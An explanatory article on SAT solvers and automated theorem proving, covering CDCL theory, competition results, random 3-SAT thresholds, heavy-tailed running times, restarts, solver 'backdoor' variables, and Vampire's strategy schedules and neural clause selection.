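*Satsuma* (Anders, Brenner and Rattan, 2026) reports that one such tool, satsuma, made the SAT solver Kissat faster on competition formulas. *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) describes a newer method that adds only clauses of one or two literals. These simplify the formula, which can expose further symmetries, so the tool can repeat the process. The method improved another solver's score by 22% on the 2025 competition's formulas.

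### What CDCL could do with perfect choices

Resolution sets a limit on CDCL, but it was unclear for years whether CDCL could reach that limit. DPLL can't. It has to derive a clause again each time it needs it, which can make its refutations exponentially longer than they have to be. In 2011, Knot Pipatsrisawat and Adnan Darwiche proved that an idealized CDCL solver can refute any unsolvable formula in time polynomial in the length of its shortest resolution refutation. The proof assumes that:

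- the solver makes ideal decisions, as if it already had the shortest refutation;
- it never deletes a learned clause;
- it restarts often enough;
- each learned clause forces a new value after the backjump, as in the example above.

The last two assumptions fit real solvers well, but the first two do not. The proof does not use activity scores, and real solvers delete most of the clauses they learn. Buss and Nordström cite a proof that *finding* short resolution refutations efficiently is impossible unless P = NP. They also cite satisfiable formulas on which choosing variables by activity can be exponentially worse than choosing at random.

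So clause learning can in principle make full use of resolution, but the theorem doesn't explain how ordinary heuristics make good decisions without access to the proof. A 2011 result by Albert Atserias, Johannes Fichte and Marc Thurley is closer to practice. If a formula has a refutation in which every clause is short, a solver can refute it efficiently even with largely random decisions, though this result also assumes that the solver never deletes a clause.

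### Competition winners since 1992

In *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) reran old solvers on the same computers, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. The table shows some of their results on formulas from two competitions.

| Solver | Notable feature | Solved from 2002 (of 100) | Solved from 2022 (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1, 1992 | Backtracking without learning | 2 | 14 |
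| GRASP, 1997 | Clause learning | 3 | 7 |
| Chaff, 2001 | Activity scores, watched literals | 32 | 47 |
| SatELite-GTI, 2005 | Simplifies the formula before the search | 64 | 148 |
| MiniSat, 2008 | Simplification and search in one program | 67 | 190 |
| MapleCOMSPS, 2016 | Switches between settings for formulas with and without solutions | 74 | 237 |
| Kissat, 2020 | Improved local search and choice of values | 80 | 276 |
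| Kissat-MAB, 2021 | More stable decisions | 80 | 284 |

GRASP introduced clause learning, the central idea of conflict-driven solvers, but did no better than Boehm1 on these formulas. Learning became useful on them only when Chaff made each step fast.

Marques-Silva and Sakallah, who had built GRASP, later argued that there had been no major breakthrough in performance for almost two decades. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) assembled *The SAT Museum* partly in response. Its figures show large gains since 2005, but these came from many refinements to CDCL.

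Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they have a stake in the result because they enter or organise the competitions. They also note that developers tune their solvers on formulas from earlier years. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because a solver from 2021 could not have been tuned on formulas from 2022. But rankings do depend on the formulas. The 2023 winner solved 285 of that year's 400 formulas, compared with 232 for the 2022 winner. On the 2022 formulas, the 2023 winner solved 272, fewer than Kissat from 2020. Entrants must submit their own formulas, and Biere and colleagues asked whether this had favoured techniques that several teams were using.

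In 2025, a modified version of Kissat won the main track with 327 of 400 formulas, according to Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*. An entry that combined Kissat with satsuma did not reach the top three. In 2026 a newer combination of the two won. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a German research group that took part, gives these results:

| Track | Winner | Time limit | Formulas solved |
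|---|---|---|---|
| Main | satsuma and Kissat | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel, 32 cores | Mallob | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| Cloud, 800 cores | Mallob | 200 seconds | 301 |

The total of 276 does not mean that solvers got worse after 2025, because the formulas were different. Mallob also used satsuma. In the cloud track it could use up to 32 times as much processor time as the main winner, but it solved only 9% more formulas. (The 2026 rules also set up separate categories for solvers that AI had written or tuned.)

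Competition scores don't show what share of practical formulas a solver can handle, because the organisers leave out many easy ones. In 2020 they discarded new formulas that MiniSat could solve within ten minutes, which reduced the 1,260 submissions to 1,012.

### The structure of industrial formulas

The number of variables in a formula is a poor guide to how difficult it is for a SAT solver. According to Buss and Nordström, solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands or even millions of variables, yet some formulas with a few hundred variables are far beyond them.

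A common explanation is that industrial formulas have a structure that solvers happen to exploit. In 2012, Carlos Ansótegui, Jesús Giráldez-Cru and Jordi Levy found that the variables in these formulas tend to form communities, with many clauses linking variables within a community and few linking different communities. Circuits can be expected to produce this pattern because each component has only a few connections to the others. The pattern also suits CDCL, since activity scores can keep the search within one community for a while and learned clauses can summarise the constraints on its variables.

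But community structure alone does not make a formula easy. In 2016, Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia showed that random formulas with a strong community structure can still require exponentially long resolution refutations. The hard problem can be inside one community or in the connections between communities.

Short refutations are a more direct explanation, since a solver can't succeed on an unsolvable formula without one. Engineers usually have a reason to believe a design works, and if they can check it component by component, there may well be a short refutation of the claim that the design fails. This is plausible for much hardware and software but hard to test, because nobody can measure the length of a large formula's shortest refutation except by finding one. It also doesn't explain why the solver's heuristics find a short refutation when one exists. Buss and Nordström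 say there is still no good theoretical explanation of why such problems stay easy after translation into SAT.

Formulas from industry can also be hard for SAT solvers. Solvers have long been good at proving that two addition circuits always give the same result, but they have struggled to do the same for multiplication circuits, even though both kinds consist of the same simple parts.

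## Why similar problems take very different times to solve

A formula's size and the kind of parts it describes do not determine how long a solver will need. To find out what does, researchers have often generated random formulas, which let them change one property and keep the rest fixed. They have also run one solver many times on the same formula. The running times can still differ enormously, so part of the difficulty comes from the solver's early choices.

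### Random 3-SAT

A program generates a random 3-SAT formula by picking three different variables for each clause and negating each of them with probability one half. The ratio of clauses to variables measures how tightly the formula constrains its solutions. A formula with 100 variables and 300 clauses has a ratio of 3.

Each clause rules out the one eighth of all assignments that make its three literals false. Ruling out every assignment therefore takes at least eight clauses, as *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT* (2026) points out. Eight are enough if they all contain the same three variables, with one clause for each combination of signs, however many other variables the formula has. Random clauses usually overlap in the assignments they rule out, so it usually takes far more of them.

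A random 3-SAT formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses has 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions on average. This average falls below 1 at about 5.19 clauses per variable, so almost no large formula above that ratio has a solution. At lower ratios, the average can be high even when many formulas have no solution. With 100 variables and 427 clauses, it is about 219,000, yet roughly half of the formulas have no solution. Some of the others have huge numbers of solutions, which raises the average.

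### The easy-hard-easy pattern

Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991), in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, looked for the hard cases of several NP-complete problems, including finding a Hamilton circuit, a round trip that visits every node of a network exactly once. They generated 20 random networks for each combination of size and average number of connections, and counted the steps a backtracking program took. The program finished quickly on networks with few connections, because it soon ran out of possible routes, and on networks with many, because it soon found a circuit. The number of steps peaked in between, where the probability of a circuit dropped to almost zero.

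They found the same pattern in graph colouring, where connected nodes must have different colours. Their results for SAT were less clear. After they simplified the formulas, those with long clauses were mostly trivial, and the only way they found to make hard ones was to translate colouring problems into SAT.

Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, showed more clearly how difficulty depends on the ratio of clauses to variables. They ran the backtracking method DPLL on random 3-SAT formulas with 20, 40 and 50 variables over a wide range of ratios. The median amount of computation peaked at a ratio of about 4.3, where about half the formulas had a solution. Earlier tests had suggested that SAT was easy on average because they used formulas with clauses of varying length, which are nearly always easy.

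The usual explanation is that at a ratio of 2 there are so many solutions that a solver can make most of its decisions arbitrarily and still find one. At a ratio of 8, contradictions appear after a few decisions, so each branch of the search ends early. Near 4.3 there are few solutions or none, and a wrong decision may not produce a contradiction until the solver has set many more variables.

Above the peak, formulas are easy for resolution-based solvers only if they have few enough variables. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* describes how early experiments showed solving time rising steeply at the peak and falling quickly after it. But Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi had proved in 1988 that at any fixed ratio above the peak, resolution refutations almost always grow exponentially with the number of variables. A higher ratio slows this growth, but it remains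 exponential. At a ratio of 8, a formula with 50 variables is easy, but one with 50,000 is hopeless for a solver based on resolution.

A sudden change from solvable to unsolvable doesn't by itself make problems hard either. A fast algorithm always works for 2-SAT, in which clauses have two literals, yet random 2-SAT formulas change from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable at exactly one clause per variable. Chvátal and Reed proved this in 1992, although Cheeseman and colleagues had reported no such boundary.

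### Where the threshold lies

The change gets sharper as formulas grow. *Evidence for a Satisfiability Threshold for Random 3CNF Formulas* (1992) reports that adding variables raised the share of satisfiable formulas at ratios below 4.2 and lowered it at higher ratios. This suggested a *satisfiability threshold*, a fixed ratio below which the probability of a solution tends to 1 and above which it tends to 0.

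Ehud Friedgut proved in the 1990s that the change is sharp for every clause length *k*, but not that the critical ratio settles on a single value as formulas grow. It could have kept moving between 4.2 and 4.3, for example. Ding, Sly and Sun ruled this out in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (2014) for all clause lengths above some unspecified fixed number, and confirmed the values that physicists had predicted. Their proof does not cover clauses of length three.

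In August 2026, *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT* (Carenini, 2026) improved the bound on how wide the transition can be. Carenini then settled the remaining cases by proving that a fixed threshold exists for every clause length of three or more. Soon afterwards, an internal OpenAI model found another proof.

Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, explains the OpenAI proof. If random clauses are added one at a time until the formula has no solution, the number needed varies between attempts, but its standard deviation grows no faster than *n* to the power 1/2 + 1/*k*. For 3-SAT that is *n*^(5/6), which becomes negligible compared with *n*. The proof then compares one large formula with two smaller ones that have the same total number of variables and, on average, the same total number of clauses. The large formula is at least as likely to have a solution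 as the two small ones are to both have one. Its critical ratio of clauses to variables therefore can't be much below the lower of theirs, which is enough to show that the ratio approaches a limit as *n* grows.

The exact threshold for 3-SAT is still unproved. The prediction of 4.267 comes from the *cavity method*, which physicists developed for disordered magnets, and nobody has justified its assumptions mathematically in general. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) proves that formulas at a ratio of 4.268 almost never have a solution, with the argument checked in Lean. The best earlier upper bound was 4.4898. *The Satisfiability Threshold of Random 3-SAT Is at Least 3.52* (Hajiaghayi and Sorkin) analyses an algorithm that almost always finds a solution below a ratio of 3.52. The threshold is therefore between 3.52 and 4.268, and almost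 certainly very close to 4.268.

### Solutions that exist but are hard to find

Search can become difficult well below the threshold at which solutions stop existing. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) describes this gap for long clauses. The threshold is near 2ᵏ ln 2 clauses per variable, but a well-known search algorithm by Amin Coja-Oghlan works only up to about 2ᵏ ln *k* / *k*. For *k* = 20, these expressions come to about 727,000 and 157,000, though they are accurate only when *k* is large.

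The solutions also break up into *clusters* at about the second figure. Solutions within a cluster are similar, but moving to a different cluster means changing many variables at once. Many variables are also *frozen*, meaning they have the same value throughout a cluster. An algorithm that sets variables one by one can easily combine a value from one cluster with a value from another, and it can't detect the mistake from nearby parts of the formula.

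This account comes largely from the physics that predicted the threshold. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) reviews how that physics developed. In 2002, Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina turned the cavity method into an algorithm called *survey propagation*, which estimates how strongly the clauses push each variable towards true or false across all clusters. It solved very large random 3-SAT formulas with ratios around 4.2, far beyond the reach of backtracking. So being close to the threshold didn't make satisfiable formulas hard for every method. However, the algorithm can't prove that a formula has no solution, and it relies on the clauses being random.

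### Why the ratio doesn't work for industrial formulas

The ratio predicts difficulty only because random formulas are, on average, alike in every other way. A formula built differently can have a low ratio and still be hard. For example, a hard random formula might have 500 variables and 2,135 clauses, a ratio of 4.27. Adding 500 new variables, each in its own new clause that it can satisfy by itself, lowers the ratio to about 2.6, well inside the easy region, but leaves the formula exactly as hard as before.

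A formula from a practical problem can also have a solution when its ratio of clauses to variables is high. One standard formula that has a solution, translated from a logistics planning problem, has 6,783 variables and 437,431 clauses, a ratio of about 64. Planning formulas contain many clauses saying that two things can't both be true, such as a truck being in two cities at once. These clauses can all be satisfied together because they describe a world in which plans are possible, while random clauses don't describe any such world.

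Structure can also make a formula harder to solve than you would expect from its size, as with formulas that encode multiplication circuits or the pigeonhole principle. A solver that does well on random formulas may therefore do badly on industrial ones, and vice versa.

Worst-case theory is even less help in predicting running times. OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a faster algorithm for SAT, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

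### Heavy-tailed running times

Cheeseman and colleagues noticed that their colouring program, which broke ties at random, sometimes took very different times on the same graph, so they suggested running several copies in parallel. In *The Satisfiability Constraint Gap*, Gent and Walsh (1994) found a few formulas with many solutions, in the region thought to be easy, that were orders of magnitude harder than typical formulas at the threshold.

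Carla Gomes, Bart Selman, Nuno Crato and Henry Kautz investigated this in experiments from 1997 to 2000. Many of the experiments used *quasigroup completion*, which is like sudoku without the boxes. The task is to complete a partly filled *n*-by-*n* grid so that each of *n* symbols appears once in every row and every column. The program worked on the cell with the fewest remaining options and broke ties at random, so each run could take a different path.

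On one 11-by-11 grid with 30% of the cells filled, the median run needed a single backtrack. As the researchers added more runs, the average kept jumping instead of settling, and climbed to about 3,500 because a few extremely long runs outweighed all the others.

This is typical of a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which the probability that the running time *T* exceeds *t* falls off as a power of *t*:

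```
P(T > t) ~ C t^(-a)
```

Here *C* and *a* are positive constants. If *C* is 1 and *a* is 0.5, with *t* in seconds, half the runs finish within 4 seconds, but 10% are still going after 100 seconds, 1% after nearly three hours, and 0.1% after eleven days. In an exponential distribution with the same median, fewer than one run in 30 million would last 100 seconds.

The mean is the area under the curve P(*T* > *t*). If *a* is less than 1, this area grows without limit as *t* increases, so the mean is infinite. In the example, the average time is 199 seconds if we stop every run at 10,000 seconds, and 1,999 seconds if we stop them at a million. If *a* is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so sample averages converge slowly and unreliably.

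Gomes and colleagues estimated that *a* was below 1 for several of their problems, which would make the mean solving time infinite. A real solver's mean time on a finite formula is finite, since even exhaustive search ends eventually. The law therefore holds only up to some enormous time, but this limit makes little difference in practice to someone waiting for a result.

These experiments also largely explain the exceptional formulas in the easy region. If a formula takes a solver a week with one random seed but one second with most others, it makes little sense to call the formula hard. In the week-long run, the solver made a bad choice early and then searched a huge space with no solution in it.

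### Restarts and the Luby sequence

The remedy is to give up on a long run and start again with different random choices. Suppose a solver finishes in 1 second with probability 0.1 and otherwise needs a million seconds. Without restarts, its mean time is

```
0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1,000,000 ≈ 900,000 seconds
```

or more than ten days. If we restart it after every second, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, so it takes ten attempts on average. The mean time is 10 seconds, and 99% of the time the solver finishes within 44.

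In the heavy-tailed example with *a* = 0.5, restarting every 3 seconds reduces the mean solving time from infinity to under 6 seconds. Gomes, Selman and Kautz also got large gains on real problems. When they added randomness and restarts to the solver Satz, its time on a logistics planning problem fell from 108 minutes to an average of 95 seconds.

Restarts don't always help. If a solver is equally likely to finish in every second, however long it has been running, restarts make no difference. If it makes steady progress, restarts lose that progress. In the example above, the solver would never finish with a limit of 0.9 seconds.

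The best limit depends on the distribution of running times, which the user seldom has in advance. In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman found a sequence of limits that works reasonably well for any distribution:

```
1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, ...
```

Each extension of the sequence repeats everything so far and then appends double its largest number. The sequence divides time evenly between short and long attempts. In the first 15 attempts, the solver spends 8 units of time on each of the lengths 1, 2, 4 and 8. Whatever the right length is, the solver soon spends a fair share of its time on attempts about that long.

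Luby and colleagues proved that if the best possible schedule takes an average of *L* steps, theirs takes at most 192 × *L* × (log₂ *L* + 5). They also proved that no schedule designed without information about the distribution can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The bound is very loose. If each unit is one second, the bound for the solver that succeeds one time in ten is about 16,000 seconds, but the actual mean is about 17 seconds.

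Because the limits keep growing, the solver can eventually complete a long search, including one that shows there is no solution. With a fixed limit and no memory of earlier attempts, it might never finish such a search. In conflict-driven solvers, each attempt builds on the ones before, so the Luby analysis doesn't strictly apply. MiniSat nevertheless used the Luby sequence, with 100 conflicts as the unit.

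### Backdoors

Restarts work only if short runs are possible, and it is surprising that they are for formulas with thousands of variables. In 2003, Ryan Williams, Gomes and Selman suggested that this happens because a few variables may matter far more than the rest. They defined a *backdoor* relative to a fast procedure, such as unit propagation, that solves easy formulas and gives up on others.

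- A set of variables is a **weak backdoor** if some way of setting them lets the fast procedure find a solution.
- It is a **strong backdoor** if, for *every* way of setting them, the procedure either finds a solution or shows that there isn't one.

Here is a small example with three variables:

```
(x ∨ y ∨ z)   (x ∨ y ∨ ¬z)   (x ∨ ¬y ∨ z)   (x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z)
```

Making *x* true satisfies every clause, so *x* alone is a weak backdoor. It isn't a strong one, because if *x* is false, each clause still has two open literals and unit propagation can't assign any variables. Setting *y* as well forces *z* to be both true and false, a contradiction, so *x* and *y* together are a strong backdoor.

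A larger version of this example, a pigeonhole formula with 100 holes and *x* added to each clause, produces both very short and very long runs. A solver that begins by making *x* true finishes at once. If it begins by making *x* false, it has to refute the pigeonhole formula before it can try *x* true, and by Haken's theorem a solver limited to resolution would need an astronomical number of steps. Choosing the first value by tossing a coin and restarting after a second would solve the problem in two attempts on average.

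Real formulas may contain many such traps, some much deeper than others. Hubie Chen, Gomes and Selman showed in 2001 how this can produce a power law. Suppose a run makes at least *k* mistakes in a row with probability (1/2)ᵏ, and each further mistake multiplies the running time by 4. The probability that a run lasts at least *t* = 4ᵏ steps is then (1/2)ᵏ, which equals *t*^(-0.5), the same law as in the example of heavy tails.

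Williams and colleagues looked for weak backdoors in formulas from planning, circuits and quasigroup problems, using the simplification steps of the solver Satz as the fast procedure. The table shows the smallest backdoors they found.

| Formula | Variables | Backdoor | Share of variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics planning | 6,783 | 12 | 0.18% |
| Adder circuit | 8,704 | 53 | 0.61% |
| Processor pipeline | 7,736 | 23 | 0.30% |
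| Quasigroup, order 30 | 1,235 | 14 | 1.1% |
| Quasigroup, order 35 | 1,597 | 15 | 0.94% |

In hard random 3-SAT formulas, by contrast, the backdoors contained about 30% of the variables. This fits the fact that solvers can handle huge industrial formulas yet fail on small random ones.

The 12 variables in the logistics formula have only 4,096 combinations of values, but there are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables from 6,783. A solver therefore needs a heuristic that tends to pick the right ones. Suppose a backdoor has five variables, and at each decision the heuristic has a one-in-two chance of picking one of them and the same chance of then giving it the right value. About one run in 4⁵ = 1,024 makes five good decisions in a row, so a solver that keeps runs short and restarts often will soon succeed. For a backdoor of 12 variables, only about one run in 17 million makes all 12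 good decisions in a row, although a formula can have many backdoors, which improves the odds.

Backdoors are more useful for explaining running times than for predicting them. Finding a smallest backdoor is a hard problem in general, and the researchers identified theirs with the help of runs that had already solved the formulas. The size of the smallest backdoor also depends on the fast procedure. A stronger procedure needs a smaller backdoor, and one that can solve the whole formula needs none.

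## First-order theorem provers and strategy schedules

Restarting a SAT solver can help it quickly solve a problem it was stuck on. First-order theorem provers extend this idea by trying a problem repeatedly, each time with different rules for choosing and simplifying formulas. They need restarts even more than SAT solvers do because their search space is usually infinite.

### What first-order logic adds

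In propositional logic, every fact has its own true-or-false variable. First-order logic has variables that stand for objects, functions that lead from one object to another, and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". One formula can therefore state that all mothers are older than their children:

```
∀x older(mother(x), x)
```

The prover can't replace *x* with every object in turn, because the function "mother" makes the list of objects endless: Ann, mother(Ann), mother(mother(Ann)) and so on. A planner could do this because its problem file lists every object.

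A proof uses only finitely many of these objects, so a systematic search will find a proof if one exists, but otherwise may never end. This is why first-order logic is only semi-decidable. No program can avoid this, because first-order formulas can describe the steps of any computer program. A method that recognised every unprovable formula could therefore also decide whether any given program will halt, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

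Sometimes a prover can still show that a conjecture doesn't follow, by finding a finite counterexample. Suppose the axioms are the formula above and the rule that if *x* is older than *y*, and *y* is older than *z*, then *x* is older than *z*. The conjecture is that everyone is older than their mother. It is refuted by a world of two people, Ann and Beth, in which Beth is the mother of both and older than both. This is absurd, but the axioms allow it. If the user adds that nobody is older than themselves, the line of mothers can't loop back, so every counterexample contains infinitely many people and a search for a finite one never ends.

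Finite counterexamples are nevertheless very useful. The Equational Theories Project, an online mathematics collaboration, asked which of 4,694 equations imply which others. *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* (2025) reports that Vampire, the most successful prover of recent years, proved 8.2 million of these implications and refuted 13.9 million. Nearly all the refutations used finite counterexamples.

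### A refutation in three steps

*The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025) describes how Vampire looks for proofs by *saturation*. Vampire negates the conjecture, converts everything to clauses, and derives consequences until it reaches the empty clause, which is a contradiction.

Take the conjecture that everyone's maternal grandmother is older than they are. Its negation is that there is an exception, whom the prover names *c*. (If the exception depended on some other object, the prover would introduce a new function instead of a name.) The clauses are:

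1. older(mother(x), x)
2. ¬older(x, y) ∨ ¬older(y, z) ∨ older(x, z)
3. ¬older(mother(mother(c)), c)

As in a SAT solver, resolution combines two clauses, one containing a literal and the other its negation. But in first-order logic the literals rarely match exactly, so the prover first looks for values of the variables that make them identical apart from the negation. This step is called *unification*. For example, older(mother(x), x) matches older(mother(mother(c)), y) if both *x* and *y* are mother(c). But *x* and mother(x) can't be unified, because no finite expression contains itself.

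A program can always determine whether two first-order expressions unify. If they do, they have a single most general unifier, as Bhayat and Suda (2024) point out in *A Higher-Order Vampire (Short Paper)*. This unifier constrains the variables no more than necessary, so one inference can cover infinitely many cases. Alan Robinson combined unification with resolution in 1965.

The refutation takes three steps:

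4. Clauses 2 and 3 give ¬older(mother(mother(c)), y) ∨ ¬older(y, c).
5. Clauses 1 and 4 give ¬older(mother(c), c), with *y* replaced by mother(c).
6. Clauses 1 and 5 give the empty clause.

In step 5, unification identified the person in the middle, *c*'s mother, without trying any candidates. But the prover could also have combined the first two clauses. That would have shown that grandmothers are older than their grandchildren, then that great-grandmothers are older than their great-grandchildren, and so on forever. Finding the proof therefore depends on which clauses the prover combines first.

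### Equations, orderings and redundant clauses

Provers handle equations with *superposition*, a rule for replacing equals with equals. It unifies one side of an equation with part of another clause, then replaces that part with the other side. From mother(Ann) = Beth and older(mother(Ann), Ann), it derives older(Beth, Ann).

Without restrictions, this would produce huge numbers of useless clauses. For example, the equation *x* + 0 = *x* can turn *a* into *a* + 0, then into (*a* + 0) + 0, and so on. Provers prevent this with a *term ordering*, which ranks expressions roughly from simple to complicated. Superposition may not replace an expression with a larger one, and the ordering also limits which literals resolution can use. Leo Bachmair and Harald Ganzinger proved in the early 1990s that a prover can obey these restrictions and still be complete.

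The ordering also lets a prover delete *redundant* clauses, those that follow from smaller ones it already has. There are three common cases:

- A clause that contains both a literal and its negation is always true, so it contributes nothing.
- A more general clause can make another unnecessary. If older(mother(x), x) is present, the prover can delete "Ann's mother is older than Ann, or Ann is rich".
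- An equation can simplify a clause. After using *x* + 0 = *x* to rewrite *p*(*a* + 0) as *p*(*a*), the prover can delete the original.

Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, measured how much the ordering helps. They used 15,500 problems from TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), the standard library for testing provers, and allowed about 12 seconds for each. Vampire's default strategy solved 55.3%, while a version with no ordering restrictions on resolution or the use of equations solved 40.4%.

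### The given-clause loop

Most saturation provers divide their clauses into an *active* set, whose members they have already combined with each other, and a *passive* set that is still waiting. They then repeat the following steps:

1. Choose a passive clause, the *given clause*, and make it active.
2. Apply the inference rules to the given clause and the other active clauses.
3. Simplify the results and delete those that are redundant.
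4. If the empty clause is among them, report a proof. Otherwise, add the remaining clauses to the passive set.

If the passive set becomes empty and the strategy is complete, the conjecture doesn't follow from the axioms. More often, the passive set grows much faster than the prover can process it. If every pair of active clauses produced one new clause, 10,000 rounds would produce about 50 million clauses, and the prover would select almost none of them.

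The choice in step 1 is therefore the most important heuristic. The standard method alternates between the oldest clause and the lightest, where weight is roughly the number of symbols. Light clauses tend to be more general and closer to the empty clause, but a prover that always chose the lightest could go almost indefinitely without choosing a heavy clause that the proof needs. With an *age-weight ratio* of 1:4, the prover chooses the oldest clause once for every four times it chooses the lightest.

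Neither rule estimates the distance to a proof, whereas a planner's heuristic estimates the distance to the goal. The prover treats the negated conjecture like any other clause unless a strategy gives it priority.

Provers with such simple guidance have nevertheless solved problems that mathematicians couldn't. In the 1930s, Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them state that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. The third, where *n* stands for "not", is

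```
n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x
```

Alfred Tarski and others tried without success to determine whether every Robbins algebra is Boolean. In 1996, William McCune's prover EQP found a proof that every one is, after a search of about eight days.

### Gandalf and the case for many strategies

A *strategy* is one complete setting of a prover's options. Vampire has about a hundred options, and a setting that helps with one problem often hurts with another. For example, Vampire can discard axioms that seem unrelated to the conjecture. When there are thousands of axioms, it may find a proof only by doing this, but it will fail if the proof needs an axiom it discarded.

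Chvalovský and colleagues used a program to build a small set of strategies for TPTP problems, each time adding one that solved the most remaining problems.

| Strategy | Problems solved alone | New problems added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,265 | 9,265 |
| 2 | 8,395 | 826 |
| 3 | 8,999 | 298 |
| 4 | 5,936 | 243 |
| 5 | 8,078 | 87 |

Strategy 4, the only one that discards axioms, solves by far the fewest problems on its own, but it adds nearly three times as many solved problems to the combination as strategy 5 does. A strategy is useful in a combination if it solves problems that the others don't.

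Tanel Tammet's prover Gandalf unexpectedly won the mixed division of CASC, the annual competition for automatic provers, in 1997. One of the main reasons was that it ran several strategies in turn and gave each a slice of the time. A list of strategies with a time limit for each is called a *schedule*. In *Regularization in Spider-Style Strategy Discovery and Schedule Construction*, Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda (2024) write that it is now well accepted that no single strategy can match a well-chosen collection. Most of the strategies in such a collection needn't be complete.

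### How Spider builds a schedule

For years, Andrei Voronkov, one of Vampire's creators, built its schedules with a program called Spider and said little about how it worked. He explained it in 2023, calling it "a secret weapon behind Vampire's success at the CASC competitions". It has four stages:

1. **Random probing.** Spider picks a problem that none of its strategies has solved and tries random settings on it.
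2. **Optimization.** When a random strategy succeeds, Spider changes its options one at a time, keeping changes that solve this problem faster. If an option makes no difference, it returns to the default value.
3. **Evaluation.** Spider runs the improved strategy on every problem in the collection and records which ones it solves and how long each takes. It then returns to the first stage.
4. **Schedule construction.** From these records, Spider chooses which strategies to run and for how long.

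Bártek and colleagues ran this process independently on 7,866 TPTP problems. Vampire's default strategy solved 4,264 of them in about two minutes each. After 20 days on 120 processor cores, they had 1,096 strategies, which together solved 6,796. The strategies differed only in their settings, including which inference rules Vampire used, so Vampire could solve another 2,532 problems without new code.

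The optimization stage made a typical strategy 4.2 times faster on the problem for which the program had found it. It also increased the number of problems a strategy solved by 9% on average, entirely because of the preference for default values. Without that preference, optimizing for one problem would have made the strategies worse on the rest.

For the last stage, Bártek and colleagues repeatedly added the slice of time that solved the most new problems per second. If five more seconds of strategy A would solve two new problems and two seconds of strategy B would solve one, they would add the time for B, since 1/2 is more than 2/5. For a two-minute limit, this method took less than a minute to produce a schedule within 1% of the best possible one, which a conventional optimizer took more than 16 hours to find.

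With 16 minutes of processor time, the limit in a recent CASC, the best schedule was predicted to solve 6,789 problems. When run with this schedule, Vampire solved 6,612. Most of the missing problems were expected to be solved at the very end of their time slices, so small variations in running time left them unsolved.

### Schedules on unseen problems

A schedule may solve the problems used to build it only because its settings were chosen to suit each one. To check for this, Bártek and colleagues repeatedly split the problems at random, built a schedule from 80% of them, and tried it on the rest. They also excluded every strategy discovered on a test problem.

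With about 32 seconds per problem, the schedules solved the equivalent of 5,986 of the 7,866 problems on the training part and 5,616 on the test part. The schedules had memorised the training problems to some extent, but most of the benefit carried over to unseen ones. The test figure is still 32% higher than what the default strategy achieved in four times as long.

Bártek and colleagues reduced the gap by giving less weight to time in the rule for choosing slices. They raised the number of newly solved problems to the power of 1.7 before dividing by the time. In the example above, the first strategy now has the higher score, 2^1.7 / 5 ≈ 0.65. The rule therefore favours longer slices of broadly useful strategies over short ones that solve a single training problem. The result fell to 5,905 on training problems but rose to 5,704 on unseen ones.

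This is good evidence that schedules work on new problems from the same library, but weaker evidence that they work on new kinds of problem. TPTP contains groups of very similar problems, and a random split can put members of the same group in both the training and test sets.

Bhayat and Suda applied the Spider method to higher-order logic, where variables can also stand for functions. In one second, their schedule solved 2,067 of 3,914 problems, nearly as many as one of their best single strategies solved in a minute (2,094). They had built the schedule using the same problems, so the comparison probably favors it somewhat.

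### Clause selection by neural network

Schedules vary the rule for choosing the given clause, but these rules still use simple features like age and weight. Chvalovský and colleagues replaced such a rule with a small neural network that scores each clause using the original problem, the clause's structure and how the prover derived it.

They trained the network on proofs Vampire had found. For each proof, they recorded which clauses were available at each choice and which of them ended up in the proof. They then adjusted the network to give better scores to the clauses that were used, ran Vampire again with the new scores, and repeated this 25 times.

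On TPTP, the default strategy solved 10,864 problems, up 27.6% from 8,511. This gain was measured on the training problems, but an earlier experiment had found a 20% gain on held-out ones. The researchers also used three collections exported from proof assistants, programs in which people write machine-checked proofs. The table shows the results on 5,000 unseen problems from each collection.

| Collection | Default strategy | With a network trained on that collection |
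|---|---|---|
| Mizar | 1,543 | 3,101 |
| Isabelle | 2,178 | 2,715 |
| Coq | 399 | 772 |

But Vampire usually did worse with a network trained on one collection than with its default strategy when it was tested on the others. The only exception was the network trained on TPTP, which helped with Mizar problems. TPTP includes 1,840 problems from Mizar, and when the researchers removed those and trained again, the advantage disappeared.

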